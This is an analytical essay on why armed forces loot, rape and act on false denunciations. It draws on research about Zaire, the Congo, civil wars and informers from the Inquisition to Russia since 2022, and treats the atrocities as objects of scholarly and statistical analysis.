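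The survey offers less evidence on whether plunder brought in people who would otherwise have stayed at home. The Revolutionary United Front abducted many of its fighters, which suggests that promises alone did not fill its ranks. In a later article, *Who Fights?*, Humphreys and Weinstein (2008) compared rival explanations of why Sierra Leoneans took part in the war and found some support for all of them. Plunder was probably one motive among several, and it may have affected how units behaved more than how large they were.

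The 2006 study also provides evidence on the arguments of Olson and Azam. If armed groups protect people whose future output they expect to share, they should be less abusive in richer districts and where they outnumber their rivals. Humphreys and Weinstein found no clear link between poverty and abuse. Units that dominated an area appeared less abusive, but the difference disappeared once the analysis included discipline, recruitment and other features of the unit. The measures were rough, since the poverty figures came from a 1989 survey, before the war. Another possible explanation is that groups with good reasons for restraint still loot because their commanders cannot make the men hold back. Humphreys and Weinstein also found no support for Azam's suggestion that leaders have a special reason to abuse their own people. After the same adjustments, units of the same ethnic group as the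 local civilians were neither more nor less abusive than others.

### Mobutu's two armies

Mobutu, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) from 1965 to 1997, paid only part of his army properly. *The Congolese National Army* (Ebenga and N'Landu, 2005) reports that his guard, the Special Presidential Division, had modern equipment and privileged funding, and that he also favoured the paratroopers and the military intelligence service. The remaining 50,000 or so soldiers often went for months without pay. They exploited or robbed the people around them, at first to make ends meet and then to enrich themselves. In the Kingasani neighbourhood, where soldiers lived in squats and camps, an unemployed graduate told The Independent that they "treat us like a field for harvesting". Many civilians came to pay the soldiers regular "contributions" to be left alone, so the threat of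 looting worked as a kind of tax.

Mobutu was short of money in his last years. Copper prices collapsed, and Zaire's copper earnings fell from US$1.4 billion in 1988 to US$218 million in 1994, according to International Monetary Fund figures in the Mail & Guardian. But lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. Africa Confidential's *Without foreign help Mobutu will not be able to quell the eastern rebellion* reports that the army and gendarmerie had 100,000 men on paper but fewer than 50,000 in reality, because dead and deserted soldiers stayed on the payroll. If the treasury was paying all those wages, it could have doubled the pay of those still serving at no extra cost. The desertions also suggest that the chance to live off civilians was not enough to keep many soldiers from leaving, or to attract new ones.

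Mobutu may also have neglected the regular army because a hungry and disorganised army is less able to stage a coup. Ebenga and N'Landu describe repeated purges on the pretext of plots that did not exist. In 1977 and 1978 the regime executed officers who had recently graduated from military academies in the United States and Belgium. Mobutu filled the guard with men from his own ethnic group and neighbouring ones.

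Whether Mobutu licensed the looting or lost control of it depends on the episode. In September 1991 unpaid paratroopers went on a rampage in Kinshasa, and civilians joined in. In January 1993 soldiers rioted again after being paid in new five-million-zaire notes, which shopkeepers refused because an opposition leader had asked them to. Human Rights Watch (1994) reports that at least 200 people died in 1991, and that in 1993 the soldiers terrorised the population instead of sharing the loot with it. Guy (2021), in *Looting, Congo style*, recalls that Mobutu fed his guard and "allowed the rank and file to loot". But this is a reporter's memory thirty years later, and Time's *Army on The Loose* reports that Mobutu called the 1991 violence an "insurrection" at the time.

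The guard's conduct is better evidence. It put down the looting both times, and in 1993 it reportedly executed hundreds of military looters, according to *Zaire Army*, a profile on the military website GlobalSecurity. The guard is unlikely to have done this if Mobutu had given his soldiers permission to loot the capital. But it also did a good deal of damage itself before it restored order, and Human Rights Watch adds that Mobutu's elite troops used the chaos to attack newspapers, churches and opposition politicians. Mobutu most likely tolerated everyday predation by the regular army but had not agreed to either riot.

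The arrangement ruined the army as a fighting force. The army was one of the first victims of its unpaid soldiers, who stole and sold its spare parts and even basic equipment. In the 1st Armoured Brigade, 70 to 80 per cent of the tanks were often out of order. A Chinese team got most of them running in 1985, but the improvement did not last. American maintenance teams found that a free lunch was a good way, and sometimes the only way, to get people to work at least half the day.

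The 31st Airborne Brigade, whose men led the looting in 1991, had once been among the better units. *Zaire Army* describes it as effective in 1978 and again in 1984, when it was paid regularly and French advisers saw to its food, training and supplies. By 1991 the pay had stopped. French support had changed too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pay, but it shows that the brigade that sacked the capital had been able to fight effectively under different conditions.

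Mobutu long survived with a weak army because foreigners fought for him. Western intervention saved him when rebels invaded from Angola in 1977, and Western, Moroccan and Israeli help saved him again in 1978. In 1991 France sent troops to evacuate its citizens but said it would not use them to prop him up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Riots, Anarchy in Zaire Bring Devastation*. The tax base was also shrinking. A Western diplomat told the Mail & Guardian that output in most of the country's main money-making sectors had fallen to about a tenth of its level five years earlier. Looting by soldiers can explain only part of this decline, since officials at every level were also stealing and demanding bribes.

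When Laurent Kabila's rebels advanced across Zaire in 1997, Mobutu found US$150 million for the army, but much of it went to foreign mercenaries. Thousands of unpaid soldiers surrendered willingly when the rebels took Kinshasa that May, and crowds taunted them as they went to disarm. One former captain told the Minnesota Daily that he expected to earn a living wage under Kabila. These men had so little to lose that they hoped for something better under a successor, so fear of one did not keep them loyal. Kabila's forces confined some 40,000 of Mobutu's former soldiers at the Kitona base, where, according to Ebenga and N'Landu, at least one in ten died of hunger and lack of medical care.

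## Sexual violence by state forces

Soldiers who rob civilians often rape them as well. Congolese troops withdrawing from the front line in South Kivu did both in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Conflict-Related Sexual Violence* (2026). A ruler has a reason to tolerate looting, since it can replace wages he owes. Rape usually saves him no money, and it gives the victims' families a lasting reason to hate his army. Where rape is common anyway, commanders either want it or fail to stop it.

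### Strategy or tolerated practice

Human Rights Watch wrote in 1995 that rape in war "routinely serves a strategic function", and many campaigners and UN officials have called it a weapon. Wood accepts that some organisations, including the Bosnian Serb militias and the Guatemalan army, used rape for military ends. But she objects that analysts often infer the purpose from the effect. If soldiers rape women in a village and the other villagers flee, this does not prove that a commander wanted the village empty. She argues that rape is often a "practice", meaning violence that soldiers begin and commanders tolerate without adopting it as policy.

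Her opening example is the 1968 massacre at Son My in Vietnam, better known as My Lai. American troops killed hundreds of civilians there and raped at least 20 women and girls. Soldiers told army investigators they had understood that they had orders, or at least permission, to kill. None of them said the same about rape, and the commander on the ground told one soldier not to commit a rape even as he was ordering his men to kill. Since an order would have given the soldiers an excuse for rape too, their failure to claim one is fairly strong evidence that there was none.

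The two accounts imply different remedies. A commander who has ordered rape can withdraw the order, but rape that soldiers commit without orders may continue even after it is banned. After two decades of "zero tolerance" policies in the US military, almost 5 per cent of active-duty servicewomen were still sexually assaulted in the year from September 2013, mostly by male colleagues. The distinction matters less for legal responsibility, because commanders in effective control of their troops are liable for sexual violence they fail to prevent, whether or not they ordered it (Cohen, Hoover Green and Wood 2013).

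### Wood's typology

Wood classifies cases by the commander's stance and the soldier's motive.

| Soldier's motive | Commander effectively prohibits rape | Commander tolerates it | Commander promotes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own wish | Rare | Practice | Policy |
| Pressure from comrades | Rare | Practice | Policy |
| Obedience | Rare | Does not arise | Policy |

The word "effectively" matters because Wood still calls rape a practice when soldiers continue it despite punishment by their commanders. In the terms used earlier for extortion, it would be forbidden abuse. Obedience is the only motive in the table that could apply to a robot, which has no desires and no comrades to impress.

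The clearest sign that sexual violence is a policy is that commanders punish soldiers who refuse to take part. An organisation also shows that it has adopted such a policy when it writes rules for the abuse, has captives medically inspected or gives victims to fighters as a reward for bravery. The Islamic State, for example, issued regulations on the enslavement of Yazidi women and girls. The policy need not have a military purpose. The Japanese army forced women into military brothels during the Second World War to avoid widespread rape of civilians.

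An unenforced ban on rape suggests that it is a practice, as does the unpunished rape of loyal or neutral civilians, because terrorising them brings no military advantage. Large differences between units in how often soldiers rape, when there is no military reason for them, suggest that some commanders tolerate it and others do not. In Vietnam, investigators found cases in every division of the US Army, but many platoons had no record of rape. Classifying a case as effective prohibition requires evidence that rape is rare and that commanders either punish it consistently or have taught their soldiers to find it unacceptable.

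Motives are harder to establish. Gang rape suggests group pressure, as does retaliation against soldiers who report their comrades. An attack by a man acting alone is more likely to reflect his own wishes. A soldier's claim that he was following orders is weak evidence that he was, because he has reason to shift the blame.

Some cases fall between practice and policy. UN investigators found that militias allied with South Sudan's government were "allowed to rape women in lieu of wages". Wood places this nearer to practice, though it could become a policy if commanders came to rely on it. In 1945, Soviet intelligence officers worried that mass rape in Germany would harm Soviet aims after the war. Stalin replied that the soldiers should have "some initiative", which comes close to authorising the rapes. Muvumba Sellström therefore proposes a continuum from explicit orders to passive permission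 in *Regulation, tolerance and deployment of wartime sexual violence* (2026). Her main case is a Burundian rebel group that had rules against sexual violence but applied them inconsistently.

### Is loose control to blame?

If rape serves the soldier's private aims, there should be more of it where superiors have less control. Butler, Mitchell and Gluch (2007), in *Security Forces and Sexual Violence*, tested this across countries. They collected data on rape and other sexual violence by police and soldiers in 2003, and measured how much discretion each political system left to its officials. They found less sexual violence where officials were more accountable and more tightly controlled, after allowing for other influences such as the size of the military and ethnic divisions.

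They call this support preliminary, and it comes from a single year. Sexual violence probably comes to light more often in countries with accountable officials, which would make those countries look worse than they are, so the true difference may be larger than the measured one. The cause is less certain. Schneider, Banholzer and Albarracin (2015) object in *Ordered Rape* that one cannot infer the motives of individual soldiers from national figures. A government that has to answer to courts and voters may also be less likely to order sexual violence, so the finding is compatible with either account.

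Avera (2025), in *Corruption among government security forces and sexual violence against civilians*, used corruption as a sign of loose control, since an officer who can take bribes unchecked can probably commit other abuses too. She recorded whether there were any reports of sexual violence by each country's security forces, in peace or war, for the years 2005 to 2008 and 2011. She then compared these records with a survey by the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International of how corrupt people believed their police and armed forces to be. Countries whose police were seen as more corrupt were more likely to have such reports. Avera's dissertation, *Sexual Violence by Government Security Forces* (2026), reports no such link for corruption in the military.

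The finding about the police is plausible, since corrupt officers at checkpoints have power over the people they stop. In South Sudan, the United Nations linked some sexual violence by the army, police and security service to extortion, and reported incidents near checkpoints and during night patrols. But the finding is based on perceived corruption, and people who have heard that the police rape detainees may call them corrupt for that reason. People also tend to deal with the police more often than with the army, so their opinions of the army may be less well informed, which could explain why Avera found no link there. A yes-or-no measure of sexual violence also puts a country with one reported case in the same category as a country with thousands.

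The dissertation also offers some evidence that leaders influence who the victims are. In the Philippines, allegations under President Aquino involved leftists and human rights activists, while under President Duterte the police sexually exploited people connected with anti-drug operations. Avera concludes that leaders can determine the use and targets of sexual violence. But they may have done so without ordering it, since a president who sends the police into poor neighbourhoods to look for drugs also decides whom an abusive officer will meet.

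### Orders to rape in eastern Congo

Schneider and colleagues asked former soldiers directly about orders. They argue that a commander who wants his men both to fight the enemy and to terrorise civilians has to use threats or rewards to get them to terrorise civilians, because most fighters prefer fighting the enemy. On this view, rape may be most common in units with strong discipline, which is the opposite of what we would expect if loose control were the cause.

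In April and May 2009 the research team interviewed 96 former fighters at reception centres in the Congolese province of South Kivu. Many had served in more than one armed group, so the survey covers 138 periods of service. Few would have admitted to raping anyone, so the interviewers asked whether people in the unit had received orders to rape civilians. Of 123 answers, 23 (19 per cent) were yes. Orders to abduct civilians and orders to kill or harm them were each more common, at about 30 per cent.

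The researchers estimated that a fighter who had been abducted into his group and feared punishment had a 63 per cent chance of having heard an order to rape, compared with 9 per cent for a fighter who had not been abducted and did not fear punishment. Because the sample was so small, the first figure could be anywhere between 27 and 99 per cent. Fighters whose commanders rewarded them with drugs had almost six times the odds of having heard such an order. Hunger was not clearly linked to hearing one, which counts against the idea that commanders offer rape as a substitute for food.

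These results are more informative about rebels than about state forces. Nearly half of the periods of service were in the Mai-Mai, local militias with close ties to the population. All five former members of one Rwandan Hutu rebel group reported orders to rape, but none of the 14 respondents who had served in the government army did. The army result is weak evidence by itself, because if one soldier in ten had heard such an order, a random sample of 14 would still include none of them 23 per cent of the time. But Maria Eriksson Baaz and Maria Stern, whose work Wood discusses, interviewed 200 soldiers of the same army, and none mentioned orders to rape either.

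Human rights organisations have nevertheless documented widespread rape by the Congolese army. Schneider and colleagues accept that this case fits the explanation based on poor discipline. Wood classifies the rape as a practice and describes it as informal pay that commanders tolerate, partly because they fear their own men. Many soldiers told Eriksson Baaz and Stern that they were frustrated because they earned too little to support a family. Schneider and colleagues point out that this explains the soldiers' anger better than it explains the brutality of many attacks. Some battalion commanders may be an exception. Wood cites research by Sara Meger, who argues that they use abuse strategically although the army's leaders do not order it.

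The survey shows that better discipline will not always reduce rape, since a commander can use the same threats to enforce a ban on rape or an order to rape. It cannot show how much of the rape in Congo followed orders, because its questions covered only orders.

### Forced recruitment and gang rape

Rape can also become common when commanders haven't ordered it and most soldiers have no strong wish to commit it. *Explaining Rape during Civil War* (Cohen 2013) used the US State Department's annual human rights reports to compare armed groups in 86 civil wars between 1980 and 2009. Groups that recruited by force were more likely to commit rape on a large scale. Forced recruitment mainly meant abduction by rebels and press-ganging by states.

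Cohen attributes the link between forced recruitment and rape to the small unit's need for cohesion. Abducted recruits are strangers who have no reason to trust one another and may hate the people who took them. Gang rape cuts their ties with home and binds them to the unit. Senior members of the unit insist that everyone take part, including women, without orders from higher commanders. In *Rape During Civil War*, Cohen reports that interviews with former fighters supported this explanation in Sierra Leone and Timor-Leste, where rape was widespread. Rape was much less common in El Salvador's civil war, where the fighters' ideology and pressure from foreign sponsors may have weakened the effect of forced recruitment.

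Unlike sexual desire, the explanation accounts for the widespread rape that Cohen and colleagues note even in some groups whose fighters have regular access to sex workers or enslaved women. It also accounts for the large share of gang rapes. In a study of 492 victims in South Kivu that Schneider and colleagues cite, 79 per cent had suffered gang rape.

But Cohen uses forced recruitment only as an indirect measure of low cohesion. Schneider and colleagues take it as a sign of strict hierarchy instead, because only an organised unit can capture recruits and keep them from deserting. The same correlation therefore supports two different explanations. The cause might also be simpler, since a commander who is willing to kidnap villagers is unlikely to care much whether his men abuse other villagers. Cohen's case studies also contain evidence for opportunity and greed as well as bonding, as Butler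 notes in a review of her book.

Researchers could distinguish bonding from obedience by asking who insisted on the rape. Pressure from fellow soldiers while officers showed no interest would support Cohen, whereas an officer's threat to punish a recruit for refusing would support Schneider and colleagues. Each explanation may be right about different groups. The bonding argument implies that when a ruler drafts unwilling men, his army can become more abusive as it grows, even if he gives no harmful orders and pays the soldiers on time.

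### Armed forces that rarely rape

Rape is far from universal in war. In the 86 civil wars Cohen studied, reports described massive rape in at least one year in 18 wars, numerous rapes in 35 and isolated cases in 18. The other 15 had no reports of rape. A Peace Research Institute Oslo study of 48 African conflicts found no reports of sexual violence by 64 per cent of the armed groups.

Wood reports that in 38 per cent of the civil wars with moderate or frequent rape, some parties committed far more of it than others. The Tamil Tigers, separatist rebels in Sri Lanka, killed many civilians but appear to have raped very few. They did not use sexual violence even when they drove tens of thousands of Muslims from the Jaffna peninsula in 1990. Their leaders imposed a puritanical code and punished offenders severely. Government soldiers and police in the same war raped some Tamil women and girls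 during operations and at checkpoints.

Commanders may forbid rape because they need the support of civilians or foreign donors, fear losing control of their men, or oppose it on ideological grounds. Some enforce the ban mainly by punishment, and others also rely on political education. Nordås (2026), in *Perpetrators of conflict-related sexual violence*, concludes from the research that the organisation a fighter belongs to, and the dynamics within it, are better predictors of whether he will commit sexual violence than his individual motives are.

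In *Wartime sexual violence*, Cohen and Wood (2025) conclude from such variation that sexual violence in war is not inevitable. The argument is sound if the variation is real, since a few armed groups that fought for years and rarely raped are enough to refute the claim that war always leads to rape. Wood thinks the differences are too sharp to result from differences in reporting alone. But the examples do not show that every ruler could achieve the same result without sacrificing more than he would accept.

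In the African study, 64 per cent of government forces were reported to have committed sexual violence, and between 2000 and 2009 they were more likely to be reported for it than rebels or pro-government militias. Cohen and colleagues find this puzzling because states usually have better training and more resources. Rebels may be more restrained because they often depend on civilians for food and shelter. Another possible reason is that states run prisons, where interrogators can use sexual violence as torture.

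Prisons also make it harder to tell whether an army is restrained. In 2013 Cohen and colleagues cited the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as one where rape appeared to be very rare. They reasoned that human rights organisations would probably have known if rape were frequent, because they were receiving reports of less violent sexual abuse. During 2025 the United Nations verified that Israeli forces had committed sexual violence against 31 Palestinians, mostly in detention, and had raped nine of them. Thirteen of the cases dated from 2025 and the rest from 2023 and 2024. Either conduct had worsened since 2013 or some earlier abuse had gone undetected. Israel has refused UN investigators access, which also prevented them from verifying released hostages' allegations of sexual violence during their captivity in Gaza.

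### What the UN figures count

The United Nations verified 9,788 cases of conflict-related sexual violence in 2025 (UN Geneva, *Conflict-related sexual violence cases more than doubled in 2025, UN warns*, 2026), up from 4,617 in 2024 (Malay Mail, 2026). The victims included 1,179 men and boys (United Nations fact sheet, 2026). The UN's annual report lists 77 parties credibly suspected of patterns of sexual violence. Fifteen are state forces, including the newly listed Russian and Israeli armed and security forces.

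The doubling is hard to interpret. The cases that the UN says it verified or documented in individual countries add up to only about 5,700, roughly 4,100 short of the total. An official Colombian register lists almost exactly that many victims, 4,113, of whom only 753 suffered the violence in 2025. If the UN included that register in its total and did not include a similar one in 2024, most of the increase comes from a change in what it counted.

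The UN counts a case in the year it verifies it, which may be long after the violence. It verified 310 cases of sexual violence by Russian forces, 280 of them against men. At least 52 took place in 2025, and the others between February 2022 and December 2024. Russia refuses access to its prisons, so investigators have to wait until prisoners are free to talk. The UN also documented 31 cases by Ukrainian forces, nine of them from 2025. Many of the 2025 cases by Russian forces occurred soon after guards transferred a prisoner to a new facility. In Wood's terms, such a regular pattern is evidence that superiors at least tolerated the abuse, and perhaps authorised it, but it does not prove that they ordered it.

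Verified cases are also a small share of all cases. In eastern Congo, medical and other services registered 90,199 cases of sexual violence between January and September 2025, mainly by armed men. The UN verified 1,534 in Congo over the full year. In the Central African Republic, services registered 1,978 cases by state forces, while the UN mission implicated them in 79. Reports may fall because survivors have fewer places to make them. Somalia lost 120 of its 200 centres for survivors, and reported cases fell by 42 per cent. Joint operations with militias can also make it harder to establish which force was responsible.

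Surveys of the general population can reach victims who never sought help, but they do not establish who the attackers were. Cohen and colleagues cite one Congolese study in which rape by intimate partners was more common than other rape, and another in which only a quarter of the victims who identified an attacker said he was not a fighter. When researchers code human rights reports instead, a country with many monitors may appear worse than one that keeps them out, and a category such as "numerous" depends on how an official described what he had heard.

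The UN verified 285 cases of sexual violence by the Congolese army in 2025, 60 per cent more than in 2024. Military judges convicted 35 soldiers of rape or sexual slavery that year, some perhaps for earlier crimes. The army has formally committed to ending sexual violence, and these convictions show that it sometimes punishes offenders. But so many cases go unreported that any one offender is probably very unlikely to be punished, as one would expect from Wood's account of a tolerated practice.

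The record of the Congolese police looks better. Cases against them have declined over five years, to seven in 2025, and the UN is considering removing them from its list. Better discipline may explain the decline, but rebels also took territory from the government in 2025, leaving fewer places where the police could commit abuses and where monitors could record them.

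## False denunciations and personal vendettas

Enforcers can also end up serving civilians' private aims. In 2003 the Colombian government arrested 74 people in the small town of Cartagena del Chairá on the word of one man, whom many locals accused of malice. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas cites the case in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), where he argues that armed groups and civilians often produce violence jointly. Armed groups want information about their enemies, and civilians can provide it, but they may also denounce personal rivals they want to get rid of.

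A government fighting rebels needs to find out who they are, because they look like everyone else. The CIA estimated that less than 1 per cent of nearly 2 million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. Soldiers can identify rebels from captured documents, paid informers or torture, but Kalyvas thinks the most common source, and probably the most effective, is denunciation, in which a civilian volunteers information about a particular person.

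Neighbours who know which families feed the rebels may also have private reasons to denounce someone, such as an unpaid debt. An officer from elsewhere cannot easily tell whether rebel support or a personal grievance prompted a report, and he may lack the time and local contacts to check. One American officer in Iraq said that out of a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence, one had worked out.

Some malicious reports are true. In Norway during the Second World War, the Germans burned down the village of Telavaag and deported all its men after learning, correctly, that British agents were passing through it. The information came from a woman who had not received her share of the coffee and other goods the agents brought. An officer who threw out every report made from spite would lose some accurate ones.

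### Where neighbours denounce and where they keep quiet

Almost every village has grudges, so grudges alone cannot explain why neighbours denounce one another in some places and not in others. Kalyvas's explanation is fear of retaliation. If a man denounces his neighbour to the army, the neighbour's family can denounce him to the rebels. Let x be what he gains from his rival's death, y what he loses if he is killed himself, and q the probability that the family's retaliation succeeds. He denounces when

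x > q × y

In Kalyvas's illustration, x is 33 and y is 100, so the man denounces if the chance of retaliation is below about one in three. That chance depends mainly on who controls the village, because the army can protect him only where it is strong.

Kalyvas uses this reasoning to predict where armed groups will target individuals for what they have supposedly done (selective violence) and where they will target people because of their group or where they live (indiscriminate violence).

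| Who controls the area | Civilians' behaviour | Predicted violence |
|---|---|---|
| Government, completely | Hardly anyone helps the rebels | None by the government; any rebel violence is indiscriminate |
| Government, mostly | Some help the rebels, and others denounce them | Mainly selective, by the government |
| Both sides equally | Many help both sides, but nobody denounces | Little or none |
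| Rebels, mostly | Some help the government, and others denounce them | Mainly selective, by the rebels |
| Rebels, completely | Hardly anyone helps the government | None by the rebels; any government violence is indiscriminate |

Surprisingly, killing is not highest in the middle row, where the two sides are evenly matched, even though each side has most to fear there from civilians who help the other. Anyone who denounces a neighbour there risks death, so neither side gets the names it wants.

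Kalyvas tested the theory in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the civil war of the 1940s. He used interviews and court archives to reconstruct events in every village, about seventy according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, and compared control with violence in each. The results, reported in the chapter *Empirics II*, broadly supported the theory. Some villages had less violence than predicted, perhaps because people who had already spared one another felt bound to do so again. Others had more, which he attributes to a desire for revenge strong enough to overcome caution.

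Two villages described in the book's *Introduction* show how much violence can depend on the residents. Manesi and Gerbesi were neighbouring villages with similar farms and many marriages between their families. In August 1944 guerrillas massacred five families in Gerbesi, and the victims' neighbours and even relatives helped plan it. The same guerrillas came to Manesi looking for victims, but the villagers thwarted them.

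In Greece, Kalyvas met several people who admitted taking part in violence but nobody who admitted denouncing anyone. He could show that killings occurred where denouncing was relatively safe, but he had to infer most of the denunciations.

Later research gives the theory mixed support, according to Kalyvas's *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (2012). American military data from Vietnam show that the communist Vietcong killed selectively most often in hamlets they mostly but not completely controlled, as he had predicted. But Rex Douglass found that the South Vietnamese government also killed selectively in contested and partly rebel-held areas, where informing on rebels should have been too dangerous. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, Gonzalo Vargas found that paramilitaries could pick out individuals even in neighbourhoods the guerrillas almost controlled, because they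 got their information mainly from guerrilla defectors. The theory seems to work best when an armed group has to rely on civilians for names.

### Informers under a secure ruler

Kalyvas's reasoning about killings in civil wars implies that denunciation should fade where a ruler has complete control. Hardly anyone there helps an enemy, so the ruler will assume that most accusations are false and ignore them, and people will stop making them. But Kalyvas accepts that state terror works differently. A secure ruler may also want to punish jokes, love affairs or religious customs, and people will always have something to report about these.

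Many Germans were ready to help the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, by denouncing others, as the historian Robert Gellately discusses in *Denunciations and Nazi Germany*. In a separate study, he sampled Gestapo files from three regions on Germans suspected of friendly or sexual relations with Polish workers. Voluntary denunciations were generally the largest single source of information, and the Gestapo's own observation supplied none, according to a University of Oregon summary. These figures don't show why people denounced others, but a Gestapo memorandum from 1941 gives some evidence of motive. So many spouses were denouncing each other that headquarters required married denouncers to state under oath whether they had begun or were considering a divorce.

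In *Denunciation and Social Control* (2017), the sociologist Patrick Bergemann used records from the Spanish Inquisition to study how rewards and threats affect what informers do. The Inquisition was looking for converts from Judaism, and their descendants, who still practised it in secret. Before 1500, an inquisitor arriving in a village usually offered 30 days of grace, during which converts who told him everything they knew, including about other people, were supposed to escape trial. From 1500, inquisitors still invited denunciations but no longer offered protection in return.

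His other case is Russia between 1613 and 1649, where people could report treason by word or deed against the tsar. Prisoners believed that useful information might get them released. Free people could expect no reward, and officials might jail them during the investigation or torture them if they seemed to be hiding something.

| Share of denunciations | Spain, protection offered | Spain, no protection | Russia, prisoners | Russia, free people |
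|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accused lived in the same village (Spain) or region (Russia) | 48% | 63% | 81% | 88% |
| Accuser had a close relationship with the accused | 27% | 51% | – | – |
| Accuser named more than one person | 23% | 13% | 18% | 3% |
| Investigators judged the report false | – | – | 74% | 28% |

Informers who wanted something from the authorities named more people and cared less about whom they named. Before 1500, a quarter of Spanish denunciations were against the dead, which satisfied the inquisitor without harming a living neighbour. After 1500, 5 per cent were. Informers with nothing to gain from the authorities tended to accuse people they knew. Among Russians who admitted lying, 18 per cent of those who were free at the time gave spite as a reason, compared with 2 per cent of prisoners.

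The comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the results. In 1492 Spain expelled Jews who refused to convert, so the population of converts changed between the two periods. Russian prisoners may have been more willing to lie than other people, as Bergemann acknowledges, and officials may have been more inclined to disbelieve them. Still, more than a quarter of the reports by free Russians were judged false, even though making one could land the informer in jail.

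Bergemann's *Judge Thy Neighbor* (2019) extends the comparison to Nazi Germany and concludes that personal resentments often drive denunciations when the authorities offer no incentives. He argues that rulers control people most effectively when they let informers choose their targets. The Gestapo had about one officer for every 10,000 residents, while the Soviet Union, which put more pressure on informers, had one secret policeman for every 500. The two countries differed in too many other ways for this comparison to prove his point. His argument also concerns whether denunciations produce obedience, not whether they are accurate. A false accusation may work almost as well as a true one to make people careful about what they say, but it doesn't help find an actual rebel.

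### Russia since 2022

Since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia has again been punishing people on the word of their neighbours. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that a neighbour twice denounced Regina Ibragimova, a single mother in Ufa, for her political views, and that a businessman in Bryansk was fined for "discrediting" the army after his neighbour reported him.

It is unclear how many of these informers are pursuing grudges. The anthropologist Alexandra Arkhipova, herself the target of a denunciation, and her colleagues had identified more than 5,500 cases by May 2023. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that she then thought most reports came from "patriots" who saw themselves as guardians of the country. A year later, in Meduza's *The state encourages it* (2024), she said that most came from ordinary people who wanted to harm their adversaries and have the police settle personal conflicts.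 The informers may have changed, or she may have learned more about them. The two motives are also hard to separate, since someone who dislikes a neighbour can sincerely believe that he is a traitor.

Some informers do not know their victims. BBC's *Ukraine war* describes one who uses the name Anna Korobkova and claims to follow the example of a grandfather who informed for Stalin's secret police. Korobkova boasts of more than 1,500 reports, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Russia is turning denunciation into state policy*. The agency says Russian courts considered 12,019 cases between February 2022 and December 2025. It belongs to a party to the war, and its total does not separate out the cases that began with a denunciation.

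Paper's *Is it true that Russians are writing denunciations on a large scale* found that police and security officers also file reports, almost always about posts, messages or comments on the social networks VK and Telegram. VK has to store its users' messages and give them to the authorities on request. The state therefore has less need for neighbours to report what people write online, though it still needs them to report conversations in places like a stairwell.

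### Officers with enemies of their own

An officer may be able to arrest someone he has a grudge against without first having to persuade another officer, as a civilian would. In 1919 Lenin complained in a letter that the Ekaterinoslav branch of the Cheka, the Soviet secret police, had become a criminal organisation that executed everyone it disliked and demanded bribes from prisoners. A single senior officer can do something similar. In 2025 Kenyan police arrested the blogger Albert Ojwang after their deputy chief complained about posts concerning him, and Ojwang died in custody.

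Grudges held by civilians and grudges held by officers call for different safeguards. Checking a civilian's story works only if the person who checks it is honest, so it is unreliable when the officer has the grudge. In one Guatemalan town, the army's local agents ran a protection racket. They staged fake battles and painted guerrilla slogans on walls to make the army believe that rebels had infiltrated the town, and the army depended on them for information about the town. Machine enforcers have no personal enemies, but somebody could still feed false reports into their targeting software.

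### What the ruler loses

False denunciations waste soldiers' time and put the wrong people in prison. Peru's special anti-terrorism courts convicted hundreds of innocent people, and by the summer of 2000 the country had released 1,089 prisoners by pardoning them or reversing their sentences. Quotas and rewards for captured or killed rebels make the problem worse, much as arrest quotas did in Kinshasa.

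False denunciations can also drive people to join the insurgents they were accused of supporting. A village chief in Vietnam recalled that officials would arrest people on false charges and torture them until they confessed, and that many people therefore joined the Vietcong despite disliking them. A Guatemalan woman told a researcher that she had joined the guerrillas to avoid being killed over an envious neighbour's denunciation.

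But Kalyvas argues that selective violence can frighten people into obedience even when it often hits the wrong targets. British intelligence concluded in 1921 that all but one of the supposed informers killed by the Irish Republican Army had told the British nothing, yet it considered the killings highly effective at discouraging informers. Since people help the other side in secret, neighbours often cannot tell whether a victim was guilty and may assume he was. This gives a ruler some reason to hide mistakes instead of correcting them. The deception fails when the mistakes are too obvious, such as when soldiers kill someone the whole village knows to be loyal.

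### Why punishing lies can silence honest witnesses

Punishing people who make false reports is an obvious remedy, but it also gives honest witnesses reason to fear the penalty, because a true report may look false if nobody can confirm it. The German army publicly whipped some false accusers in the occupied Soviet Union, and Russia's Law Code of 1649 had three articles on punishing them.

Let P be the penalty for a false report, d the chance that investigators recognise a lie, and m the chance that they mistake a true report for one. A liar keeps quiet when d × P exceeds what he gains from harming his rival. An honest witness keeps quiet when m × P exceeds what he gains from reporting, which may be only the satisfaction of doing his duty.

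Suppose, as an invented example, that reporting is worth 20 to the liar and 5 to the witness, and that investigators recognise three lies in ten but also mistake one true report in ten for a lie. With a penalty of 60, the liar's average loss is 18, so he still reports. The witness's is 6, so he stays silent. If better investigators recognised six lies in ten, a penalty of 40 would deter the liar, whose average loss would be 24, but not the witness, whose average loss would be 4. Harsh penalties therefore do the most good where the state investigates well, although such a state also needs them least.

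Whether people report depends partly on the rewards or retaliation they expect from the authorities and their peers, Bergemann says in a Knowable Magazine interview that appears in The Wire's *See Something, Say Something*. Anonymity protects witnesses from retaliation, but also protects liars. In the Iraqi town of Tal Afar, American commanders planned to show local sheikhs a list of 1,400 suspected insurgents and ask them to confirm or deny each name. They dropped the idea because few sheikhs would do so in front of other Iraqis.

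Requiring corroboration frightens informers less than a penalty for false denunciation does. In Kenya in the 1950s, the British had several hooded informers look at the same suspects, expecting that two or three would recognise a real rebel. Such a rule discards true reports that only one person can make, and it fails if informers with a common enemy agree on a story beforehand. Kalyvas found few examples of effective cross-checking in civil wars, especially outside areas that one side fully controlled. The Chinese Communists introduced appeals but had to suspend them in times of crisis.

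A ruler can instead discourage false denunciations by reducing what the liar gains. Nazi Germany's justice ministry announced that denouncing a spouse would not automatically win a divorce case, even if the accusation was of a serious crime and proved true. This removed one advantage of denunciation without threatening honest informers, but it did not deter people who wanted to see an enemy punished.

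Posting enforcers away from home separates them from the people they hold grudges against. In 1864 a Union army inspector general found that many soldiers in Missouri had enemies there whom they wanted to punish, and he recommended using troops from other states. Those troops would have had no grudges in Missouri, but they would have had to ask locals whom to arrest.

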